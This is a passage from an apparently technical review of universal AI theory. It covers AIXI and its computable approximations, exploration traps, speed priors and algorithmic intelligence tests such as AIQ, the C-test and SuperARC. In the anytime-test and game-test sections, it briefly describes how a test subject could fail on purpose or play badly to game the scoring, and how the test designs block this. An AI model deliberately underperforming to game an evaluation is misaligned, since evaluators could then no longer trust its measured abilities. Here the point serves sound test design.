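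Thompson sampling usually earned less reward than AIXI, although it has the better guarantee. For each environment it drew, it planned to go to one particular tile and wait there. If that tile was more than six moves away, the agent couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach it. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues let both agents plan ten moves ahead and gave them 100 milliseconds per move, because planning for one environment takes less computation than planning for all of them at once.

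The agents used simple priors over small sets of mazes, so these results don't test the universal prior. They do show that a guarantee about the distant future can be a poor guide to the first few hundred rounds.

### An agent without a model of its world

The agents discussed so far all predict what the environment will do. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that predicts only its own future reward. In each round, AIQI estimates the total discounted reward it would get over the next H rounds if it took each available action and then followed its usual policy. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

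AIQI makes these estimates by averaging over many possible predictors, giving more weight to those that have been right, much as AIXI does with environments. The total for a given round isn't available until H rounds later, so AIQI divides the rounds among N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each handles every Nth round. The result of a predictor's last estimate is then available before it has to make its next one.

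The paper proves that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within any chosen margin ε, with probability 1. The margin can't shrink to zero for a fixed version of AIQI, because the agent never stops making random moves. For a margin of 0.1 with γ = 0.95, the proof requires at most one random move in 2,000 rounds, totals that cover 149 rounds, and at least 226 separate predictors.

The proof also requires a grain of truth, which here means that the predictors AIQI considers include the correct one for its own behaviour. This condition is hard to satisfy because that behaviour depends on the predictors, but a known construction satisfies it.

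The random moves ensure that AIQI tests its estimates for actions it would otherwise avoid. But with two actions to choose from, the chance that random moves alone produce a particular sequence of ten actions is about 10^-36, so "eventually" may mean a very long time.

AIQI is not self-optimising. If it watches a chess player who always reaches winning positions and then loses, it learns that those positions lead to defeat, because it predicts the rewards of whatever policy produced the history. AIXI would learn the rules from the same games and could work out how to win. AIQI's guarantee therefore covers only histories it produces itself.

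### The trap problem

All these guarantees measure how far an agent falls short of the best it could do from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that enters an inescapable hell therefore counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there.

Asymptotic optimality also forces agents into traps. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a round as long as it doesn't press a red button. In one environment, pressing the button changes the reward to 1 forever, and in another it changes it to 0 forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press the button in the first environment, or it would miss half the reward in every round. The two environments look the same until it does, so it will press the button in the second one too. Leike, using a formulation by the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't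 asymptotically optimal.

If AIXI assigns the good environment a probability of 0.001, it never presses the button, because pressing is worth 0.001 and leaving it alone is worth 0.5. Inq, with the same beliefs, soon presses it. In Cohen and colleagues' formula, the chance of exploring depends on the information an expedition is expected to yield, but not on the reward it might destroy. Pressing the button would resolve about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. If Inq's chance of exploring equals the expected information in bits, it has at least a 99% chance of pressing the button within about 400 rounds. AIQI, with one random move in 2,000 and two actions to choose from, would press it by accident about once in 4,000 rounds. Leike and Hutter likewise object that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

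Another standard, regret, does include the damage. An agent's regret is how much less total reward it has earned since the first round than the best policy would have. In Hutter's pair of heaven and hell environments, every deterministic policy goes to hell in one of the two, where its regret grows by 1 every round. So no agent can keep its average regret low in all computable environments.

Leike shows that the two standards are compatible in environments that allow recovery. In such an environment, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a long time can switch to the best policy and expect almost as much reward from then on as if it had followed that policy all along. The average regret of Thompson sampling goes to zero in these environments if the horizon grows, but more slowly than the agent's age. The growing horizon helps because 20 rounds of recovery take up the whole horizon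 of an agent that looks 20 rounds ahead, but only 1% of the horizon of one that looks 2,000 rounds ahead.

Asymptotic optimality is a reasonable goal for an agent that can recover from any mistake. It is hard to defend as a general standard of rationality, because it would make a person irrational for not tasting every unknown mushroom. AIXI's caution is more sensible in this case, but only because its prior happens to be sensible about the button. With a dogmatic prior, it would be just as cautious about harmless actions.

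Leike still considers asymptotic optimality the only standard proposed so far that some agent can meet, that excludes some policies, and that doesn't depend on a prior. But the standard doesn't limit how long learning may take, so an agent can waste its first billion rounds and still meet it.

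## Computable versions of the ideal agent

AIXI cannot run on any computer, because no program can compute the universal mixture's predictions. Researchers have worked out how far AIXI is from being computable and built weaker agents that can run.

### How far AIXI is from computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places AIXI on a scale that logicians use to rank problems by difficulty. A problem is computable if a program can give the answer and stop. It is limit-computable if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled.

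Whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable. A computer can start with the guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but a "no" could still be wrong after a trillion steps. Whether a program stops on every input is harder, and no computer's guesses settle on the right answer for every program. Problems this hard require at least a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program stops.

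Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit-computable, because ordinary computers can't approximate anything less computable, and an ideal they can't approximate would be useless as a guide to practical research.

They prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could run that program and give no reward while the agent does what the program predicts, then a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would earn nothing there and come to expect almost nothing from its own policy. As in the proof that AIXI stops exploring, the true environment's weight never falls, so the value of deviating would never drop below a fixed positive minimum. AIXI would eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

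Two obstacles keep AIXI from being limit-computable, and the first is ties between actions. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, a program's estimates of their values approach 0.5, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because the program can never confirm that the values are equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids the problem. For instance, it can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by 0.01. If the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely many times.

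The second obstacle is that Hutter's 2005 book defined value for an endless life by counting only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. Under that definition, the agent chooses the second action. The agent also has to know which programs run forever, which can be a question of the harder kind. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives before the environment ends.

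| Agent | Level |
|---|---|
| Knows its computable, never-ending environment; within a margin of the best | Computable |
| Knows its computable, never-ending environment; exactly the best | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting all rewards; within a margin of the best | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting all rewards; exactly the best | At most one level above limit-computable |
| AIXI with the 2005 definition and discounting; within a margin of the best | Above limit-computable on some reference machines |

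The margin can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older, so accepting one costs little.

On some reference machines, even a rough approximation of AIXI is not computable. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a large weight to an environment whose rewards depend on whether a particular program stops. After a certain signal, one action gives a reward of 0.5 for the rest of the agent's life. The other gives 1 if the program eventually stops, but the environment ends if it never does. An agent whose value is always within 1/9 of the best must choose the second action exactly when the program stops. Its choices would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

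### Why a table is not a solution

Although AIXI is incomputable, a finite table of moves can come as close as one likes to its score, as it can for any other policy. Leike and Hutter prove this by bounding the difference. Take any policy π, store its actions for the first k rounds in a table, and let a new policy follow the table and then repeat one fixed action forever. The two policies earn the same expected reward in the first k rounds of every environment. With geometric discounting, the later rounds have only a share γ^k of the total weight, so the policies' values differ by at most γ^k in every environment. The weights of the environments add up to at most 1, so

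|Υ(π) − Υ(table)| ≤ γ^k

With γ = 0.95, 90 rounds are enough to bring the difference below 0.01.

Such a table would be enormous, but the main difficulty is that the proof takes the actions of π as given, and AIXI is incomputable. For each k, some program contains the right table, but no single program can produce the right tables for all k, because that program would compute AIXI.

One could estimate every table's score from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimates approach the true scores, but a table whose estimate is currently lower may still end up with the highest score, and there is no general way to rule this out.

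### AIXItl and its proofs

In 2000, Hutter outlined a computable version of the ideal agent, which became AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward under the universal mixture. AIXItl takes the action from the program with the highest estimate.

Without a check on these estimates, a program that always output the maximum would be chosen every round. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof, of at most n bits, that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward. Before its first action, AIXItl goes through all strings of n bits and keeps the programs covered by valid proofs. In each round it then runs all these programs and sets the estimate to zero for any that takes too long.

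The search for proofs takes about n² × 2^n steps, and each round after that takes about 2^l × t. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, a round takes about 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years to choose a single action. The search for proofs would take far longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within its limits whose claims have a short enough proof. Hutter lists several weaknesses in this guarantee. A program may act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high claim, or its claims may be correct but have only a very long proof or none. Programs must also take over from one another in the middle of a plan, which can go badly, as when one chess player continues another's game.

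Leike found a reference machine on which AIXItl has no programs to choose from. It works like an ordinary machine, except that in round k it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, every program would output a value estimate of 2, although the true value can't exceed 1. So a proof that a program never overestimates its value would prove that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that it is free of contradictions unless it contains one. If AIXItl uses Peano arithmetic for its proofs, no program qualifies, however large t, l and n are. Leike calls the resulting prior the Gödel prior.

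If arithmetic is consistent, the search never finds anything, so the machine gives the same output as the ordinary one and AIXI's choices are unaffected. The problem comes from how the machine is described, and leaving out the search would remove it. But Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, in some sense, as its limits grow, and this example shows that it need not.

Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. A simpler method is to run the limit-computable version of AIXI for a fixed time and take its latest output. This agent is computable and approaches AIXI as the time limit grows, although nobody can tell how much time is enough.

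### Charging for running time

Another approach is to change the prior so that slow programs count for less. Levin proposed a measure of complexity, Kt, that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(steps p takes to print x) }

Doubling the running time then has the same effect as adding one bit to the program's length. Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar idea in 2002 to define the speed prior. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proposed a variant in which each program's weight is 2^-length divided by its running time. They showed that Schmidhuber's version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using 2^-(2 × length) divided by the running time, so each extra bit of length divides the weight by four rather than two.

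Suppose a 20-bit program takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion) to print some data, and a 40-bit program takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand) to print the same data.

| | Short, slow program | Long, fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by length alone | 2^-20 | 2^-40 |
| Filan and colleagues' weight | 2^-60 | 2^-50 |
| Schmidhuber's weight (up to a constant) | 2^-80 | 2^-90 |

By length alone, the slow program has about a million times the weight of the fast one. In the variant, the fast program has about a thousand times the weight of the slow one. In Schmidhuber's version, the slow program has about a thousand times the weight of the fast one, because the penalty counts the fast program's extra 20 bits twice. Under both speed priors, though, if one program's running time grows faster than another's as the data get longer, the first program's share of the weight eventually goes to zero.

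A speed prior can still predict well. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. The variant then gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^-100 / n². By the same argument as for Solomonoff's predictor, it makes at most 100 + 2 log₂ n wrong guesses. That is about 140 in the first million bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's predictor. Filan and colleagues also proved a bound for random data whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. They left open whether Schmidhuber's version predicts such data well.

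The prior used by Filan and colleagues is also computable but impractical. The best general method they found for computing it takes doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2^n), and they proved that polynomial time is not enough. For n = 10, 2^(2^n) is about 10^308.

The speed prior also makes the substantial assumption that the world is unlikely to produce data that take long to compute. In the variant, the sequences that no program can print within a million steps have a combined probability of at most one in a million. This assumption is better suited to predicting the output of a fast computer program than to studying the chemistry of large biological molecules, which Hutter gives as an example of an environment that is hard to calculate.

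### Context trees and sampled futures

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, the first well-known approximation of AIXI that could learn small games. The agent replaces the class of all programs with context trees, and exhaustive planning with random sampling.

A context tree predicts each bit from the bits just before it. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might use one bit if the last bit was a 0 and three if it was a 1. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and the number roughly squares with each extra level. Context tree weighting, the CTW in the name, averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth and gives smaller trees more weight. A recursive formula keeps the time for each update proportional to the maximum depth.

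The agent plans by simulating possible futures with this model. If there are four actions, looking 12 rounds ahead means comparing about 17 million action sequences, before counting the percepts that could follow them. Monte Carlo tree search samples some of these futures and runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far.

One of the test games was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. An agent that learns this can win by playing paper after each loss to rock. If it plays at random in the other rounds, it gets this chance in a tenth of all rounds, so it earns an average of 0.1 a round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. It can raise the average to 0.25 by playing scissors in the other rounds. Scissors wins and loses equally often against random play, but it loses only to rock, so a certain win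 follows every loss.

Veness and colleagues also tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. In Pac-Man, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless. This was impressive for 2011 because the agent started without the rules of any of these games. But context trees can represent only a tiny part of the class of computable environments. A tree with a depth of 96 bits can't use anything the agent saw more than 96 bits ago, and it can't learn to calculate the digits of π.

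*A Model-Free Universal AI* compares MC-AIXI-CTW with a similar approximation of AIQI, the agent that predicts only its own future reward. The AIQI version also uses context trees, but it doesn't simulate futures, so it chooses its actions much faster. The tasks were the rock-paper-scissors game, the simplified poker and a search for a goal on a 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. Given the same limited computing time, the AIQI version earned more reward in all three.

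The comparison favours AIQI's version in some respects. It played 100,000 rounds. To save time, MC-AIXI-CTW played only 10,000 and, in the grid task, ran fewer simulations per move than usual. With orders of magnitude more computation, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance in these tasks. The result is evidence that AIQI's version uses less computation, but not that it needs less experience.

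### Neural networks trained on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to teach neural networks Solomonoff's method. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict each next symbol of the output. They measured error with the logarithmic loss used in Solomonoff's theorem. Predicting with the probabilities of the process that generated the data gives the lowest average loss, so a network trained perfectly on the outputs of random programs would have learned the universal mixture's predictions.

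In practice the programs had to stop after a limited time, so the networks learned from something closer to a speed prior. Larger networks predicted better, and training on the random programs also helped them predict other kinds of sequences, such as some produced by simple grammars. This method does the heavy computation during training, so a trained network can predict quickly. But the guarantee for perfect training doesn't extend to real networks, which may fail on patterns that were rare in the training data. The experiments tested only prediction, so an agent built on such a network would still have to explore and plan.

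### Rationality for a limited machine

All these methods start with an ideal that ignores computational limits and then look for a version that can run in practice. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) instead puts the limits into the definition of rationality. Given a machine, a set of environments with their probabilities, and a measure of success, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on that machine has higher expected success. The environment keeps running while the program computes, so the program's speed can affect its success.

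For example, suppose letters reach a sorting machine every two seconds. One program takes a second per letter and sorts 90% correctly, while another takes ten seconds and sorts 99% correctly. The slow program misses four out of five letters while it processes one, so it sorts only about 20% of all letters correctly, and the fast program is better for this machine. If the machine computed ten times as fast, the slow program could process every letter and would be the better one.

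If only finitely many programs fit on the machine, one of them must be at least as good as all the others, so some program always meets the standard. Finding it can be very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets it by matching the best one on sufficiently hard problems, and it may run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. This standard is useful if the factor is small, such as 2, but not if it is 2^100. AIXItl has a loosely similar guarantee for programs with short proofs, but its factor is about 2^l.

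Legg and Hutter reply, as they did to definitions of intelligence that require efficiency, that how well an agent does and how many resources it uses are separate questions. Hutter says that separating learning speed from computing time was one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. He illustrates this with RSA, a widely used encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. AIXI can learn to read RSA-encrypted messages from little data, because a short program can find the factors by trying all the possibilities. The program would take far too long on any real computer, but the theory measures AIXI's learning speed only in rounds of interaction.

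This separation is reasonable for a score, since one can measure what a system achieves and report the computation it uses separately. It is less satisfactory for a standard of how to make decisions, because a doctor deciding whether to think for another minute while a patient gets worse can learn nothing from an agent whose thinking takes no time. Bounded optimality applies to the doctor's problem, but it takes the probabilities of the environments as given, so someone still has to choose a prior.

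## Tests that estimate the score for real agents

Every agent that runs on a computer has a Legg–Hutter score, but nobody can calculate it. Several researchers have tried to estimate these scores by experiment, which requires replacing most parts of the formula with procedures a tester can carry out.

### Making the measure finite

The formula covers infinitely many environments, and each may go on forever, so a test needs a finite sample of environments and a limit on the number of rounds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that a short program may run for a very long time between two percepts, so the environment needs a time limit too. Testers also have to drop the cap on total reward, because they can't check whether an arbitrary program stays within it. They usually limit the reward in each round instead.

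Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so a test has to work without calculating it. The test can use a computable substitute, such as a version of Levin's Kt, which counts running time as well as program length. Or it can generate programs at random, so that nobody has to know how complex the resulting environments are.

The formula also assumes that the agent starts every environment with an empty history. A tester can reset a program between environments, but a person may remember what worked last time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore never give a subject the same environment twice.

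### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, describes the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that uses randomly chosen programs as environments. Its reference machine runs BF, a programming language by Urban Müller with eight symbols. Two move a pointer along a tape of numbers, two raise or lower the number under the pointer, one reads input, one writes output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol, which writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance.

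To create an environment, the computer picks random bits until they spell the symbol that ends a program. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling itself supplies the weights. The estimate is then a plain average over N programs:

AIQ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

where V₁ is the reward the agent earned in one trial of the first program, and so on. This saves an enormous amount of work. For an earlier test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs. The disadvantage is that the tester knows only the length of one program for each environment, and there may be a shorter one.

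In each round, the computer puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first number the program writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, about one in ten. They also delete code that does nothing, such as "+-", and reject programs that never read an action or never write a result.

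The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the rewards, as on the symmetric machine that Alexander and Hutter later built. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random, therefore has an AIQ of zero. For example, the program ",." reads an action and writes it as the reward. If actions are numbered 0 to 4, an agent that always chooses 4 earns 100 a round in this environment and −100 in the reversed version, for an average of zero. An agent that learns from its rewards can earn close to 100 in both.

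### Getting a reliable average

Estimating the score with a simple average takes many samples, and each sample can take tens of thousands of rounds. Running the test on several processor cores made it about ten times faster. Legg and Veness also used three statistical methods to get a more precise estimate from the same number of samples.

With stratified sampling, the tester sorts programs into groups, here by length and by certain patterns of symbols, and draws more from the groups where results vary most. Suppose short programs have 40% of the probability, but an agent's results on them vary only a sixth as much as on long ones. It is then best to use only 10% of the trials on short programs and correct for this when averaging. Stratified sampling made the test about four times as efficient. For one agent, it cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to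 20%.

The second method is to give two agents the same programs when comparing them, so that neither gets an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If each agent's results have a variance of 2,500 and the correlation between them is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 500. With separate samples it would be 5,000, so the tester would need ten times as many trials for the same precision.

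The third method is to run every program twice, once with the rewards reversed. This greatly improved efficiency for the random agent, whose good and bad luck largely cancelled out, but typically improved it by less than a factor of 1.5 for the other agents.

### How the agents ranked

Legg and Veness compared six kinds of agent, using 10,000 samples for each except MC-AIXI, the context-tree approximation of AIXI, which needed too much computation. With five symbols on the tape and 100,000 rounds in each environment, the order was:

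| Rank | Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also updates its estimates for earlier choices |
| 4 | Q(0) | Estimates future reward for each pair of observation and action |
| 5 | Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
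| 6 | Random | Acts at random |

All the learning agents scored lower in shorter trials because they had less time to learn. The simpler agents still ranked in the same order, but MC-AIXI fell behind, and attempts to improve its scores in short trials failed. Its model of the world seems to take longer to learn but to be more useful eventually. The ranking of agents by intelligence therefore depends partly on how many rounds the tester allows, much as it depended on γ in the discounted version of the score.

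The tests also varied MC-AIXI's power. Simulating more futures per move consistently raised its AIQ in trials of 50,000 rounds. Deeper context trees seemed to help only up to a depth of about 8, but the margins of error were too wide to confirm this.

To see how much the reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols to 2, 10 and 20, added more observations, and swapped the order of reward and observation. Learning took longer with more symbols or observations, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. These are small changes to one machine, so the tests don't show what would happen with a language built around lists or logical rules, which would favour agents good at those things. Legg and Veness find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first machine they tried.

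In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiment. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of possible actions had some effect on the results, contrary to Legg and Veness's findings. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall, but warns that it depends on the reference machine and the settings, and that its environments may not be complex enough.

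A later experiment makes that worry more serious. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two agents that learn with neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. With little training, the differences in score were large, but with enough training, the agents' best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, a table-based method from 1989. Vadinský and Zeman take the results as evidence that the test is useful, and it does separate fast learners from slow ones. But if much more flexible agents end up with about the same score, the environments may offer little that a simple table-based method can't learn.

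### Letter series and the C-test

The earlier test that required so much computation was the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. It looks like part of an ordinary IQ test. The subject sees a series of letters and has to continue it, and a computer generates the series and calculates their complexity using Kt. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give three examples:

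| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The first series moves three letters forward each time. The second alternates between two simpler series, one going backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards (a, c, e, g). The rule behind the third is harder to spot.

Many rules fit any finite series, as the example 2, 4, 6, 8 showed. The C-test therefore includes a series only if no other rule of similar complexity explains every letter. This makes the intended answer less debatable and less dependent on the reference machine, because a small change in program lengths won't make another rule the simplest.

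People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their results on a standard IQ test, which is good evidence that Kt captures part of what makes such questions hard for people. But a machine with a high score isn't necessarily intelligent. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly simple program that regularly scored close to the human average of 100 on various IQ tests. According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, this result confirmed that the C-test had important limitations too, since a specialised program can do well on such questions without being able to do anything else.

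The C-test also leaves out exploration and planning, because the letters stay the same whatever the subject answers.

### Why random programs make a poor exam

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test that would work for people, animals and machines. AIQ is impractical for people because, at one move a second, a person would need about 28 hours for one environment of 100,000 rounds and over 30 years for 10,000 environments.

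A smaller sample would leave another problem, which is that very simple environments get most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would get about 95% of it. How serious this is depends on the reference machine. Legg and Veness found that BF programs of 20 symbols or more had a significant share of the probability, and that many programs of 30 symbols produced environments they couldn't make sense of.

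Choosing only environments with long programs doesn't guarantee a hard test either. Suppose an environment is simple unless the agent's first 20 moves follow one particular sequence, which leads to a very complicated region. The environment's complexity is high, but if the agent has two possible moves at each step and chooses at random, it has less than one chance in a million of reaching that region.

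Some environments are also useless for comparing agents because they give every agent the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow only environments where the agent's next few actions can always affect its reward. This excludes heaven and hell, but an agent can still make a lasting mistake by getting stuck in a worse region where its choices matter. They also require environments to be balanced, so that random play earns zero on average.

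Hernández-Orallo's later paper *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) replaces the universal distribution with weights that depend on difficulty. A task's difficulty depends on how complex an acceptable policy for it has to be, so an environment that always gives full reward would count as easy, however complex the environment is.

Using difficulty to set an agent's prior would be wishful thinking, but an examiner isn't guessing which environment is real, so it can reasonably choose questions that distinguish good agents from bad ones. However, a test with different weights no longer estimates how close an agent comes to AIXI.

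### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's main proposal is a test that adapts to the subject and that the examiner can stop at any time. It starts with the simplest environments and allows a microsecond for the first. The time allowed grows by half after each environment. After 34 environments, it reaches about one second, and the whole test has lasted about two seconds. By then, a fast program may have played thousands of rounds, while a person is just about to make a first move.

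The complexity of the next environment depends on the subject's average reward, which lies between −1 and 1:

new complexity = old complexity × (1 + reward / 2)

A subject who averages a reward of 0.8 in an environment of complexity 10 moves up to one of complexity 14. If the subject then averages −0.2, the next environment has a complexity of 12.6. An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. The final score is the average reward over all the environments.

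This design has to prevent cheating. A subject could fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but a large drop in complexity requires large negative rewards, which also lower the final score. A subject could also act at random until its average happened to be positive and then stop, so the examiner ignores some of the later rewards if the subject stops early. For example, a subject that makes ten moves in the first tenth of the time and then does nothing gets credit only for the first move.

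The anYnt project tried to turn these ideas into a working test for many kinds of subjects (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2012, *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*). In trials that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues published in 2011, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program in small environments with three, six or nine states. Random rules determined where each action led, while the rewards and punishments moved among the states along a fixed path.

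Legg and Hutter had warned that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, so this result doesn't refute their definition. Nor does it confirm their guess, because the environments didn't come from a universal machine. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of these environments suited algorithms better than people. Another possible reason is that the environments contained no other agents, so social intelligence didn't help. A test that doesn't distinguish a person from a small table of averages misses much of what people usually mean by intelligence.

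### Games as environments

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes testing agents only on games, which a computer would generate at random from a language for describing their rules. Games are easy to score, and people already find them interesting. An agent couldn't prepare for a particular game, as Deep Blue did for chess, because it wouldn't know which games would come up.

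The agent gets a fixed amount of computing time to practice and be evaluated on each game. It chooses when to switch from practice to evaluation, and can't switch back. The game restarts at the switch, and only the average reward from the evaluation counts, so a cautious agent can experiment during practice without losing points. If the tester measured improvement instead, an agent could cheat by playing badly at first.

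Some agents need more practice to do well, so a test should also include games with more time. In one version, a round of eight games has four with the basic time allowance, two with twice as much, one with four times as much and one with eight times as much. Later rounds include more games and longer allowances, so the estimate improves for as long as the test runs.

The proposal makes the test more relevant to people by giving up some generality. Each game's weight depends on the language that describes it, and Schaul and colleagues openly want a language with a suitable bias. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the resulting score measures game-playing.

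### Testing present AI systems

Scores are hard to compare between people and AI systems because a lower score may reflect different goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle game in which an AI system may pursue only the score while a person gives up some points to have more fun. Measuring each one's reward directly wouldn't help, because nobody knows how to put a person's feelings and a program's reward signal on the same scale.

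Chen also objects that nobody can list all environments, so any test will be biased towards those it includes. This is less of a problem for AIQ than it sounds, because a random sample can give a fair estimate of an average over infinitely many environments, just as a poll can for a large population. But that average covers only BF programs that pass the filters, so the estimate doesn't show how well an agent would do in a hospital or an office.

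Recent tests of language models use algorithmic complexity more directly. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model gets a sequence of numbers and has to write the shortest program that prints it. One example is a 592-bit sequence built from a list, three runs of evenly spaced numbers and a repeated section. The common compression program gzip can't shorten it, but a program that describes its structure needs only 320 bits.

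A computer can check each answer by running the program, and the length of a correct program is an upper limit on the sequence's complexity. We can therefore compare two models by the lengths of their correct programs without knowing the shortest possible one. On short pieces of text, audio and DNA, GPT-4o's programs failed to reproduce the sequence 40% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B's failed 78% of the time. A much smaller model that Yoran and colleagues trained on artificial sequences beat both on artificial sequences but did poorly on real data. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

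In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each. A correct formula gets full weight if it expresses a pattern, a tenth if it only lists the positions of the ones, and a hundredth if it copies the sequence. The score also depends on how much the formula compresses the sequence.

| Model | Pattern | Positions | Copy | Wrong | Score |
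|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 also scored 0.000. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models are often worse than older ones at basic algorithmic reasoning, and that language models are far from general intelligence.

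The results are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Copying a short sequence is easy, so when a model gets all 100 wrong, the score may be better explained by the model trying something more ambitious, or by how the test elicits and checks answers, than by a lack of intelligence. The scoring rule also conflicts with the theory when a sequence has no pattern. Copying such a sequence is close to the shortest possible program, but the rule gives a copy only a hundredth of the weight. For short sequences, complexity also depends heavily on the reference machine.

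The paper's own method gets a perfect score of 1.000 by design, because the test uses the same method to measure compression. The method estimates the complexity of short sequences by running a huge number of small programs and recording what they print. AIXI also scores 1.000 in the published ranking, although nobody can run it.

Models did much better on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised formulas and base their main ranking on binary sequences alone. Memorisation is a reasonable concern, but people also solve such problems partly by recognising familiar patterns.

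Both tests measure how well a model describes data it has already received. The model takes no actions that affect what it sees next, so the tests don't measure how well it would explore or plan in an unfamiliar environment.

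## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

In a test such as AIQ, nothing in the simulated environment can alter the computer that chooses the agent's moves. AIXI is based on the same assumption about the whole world. The agent sends actions to the world and receives percepts from it, and the two do not interact in any other way. Critics call this view dualist or Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from matter.

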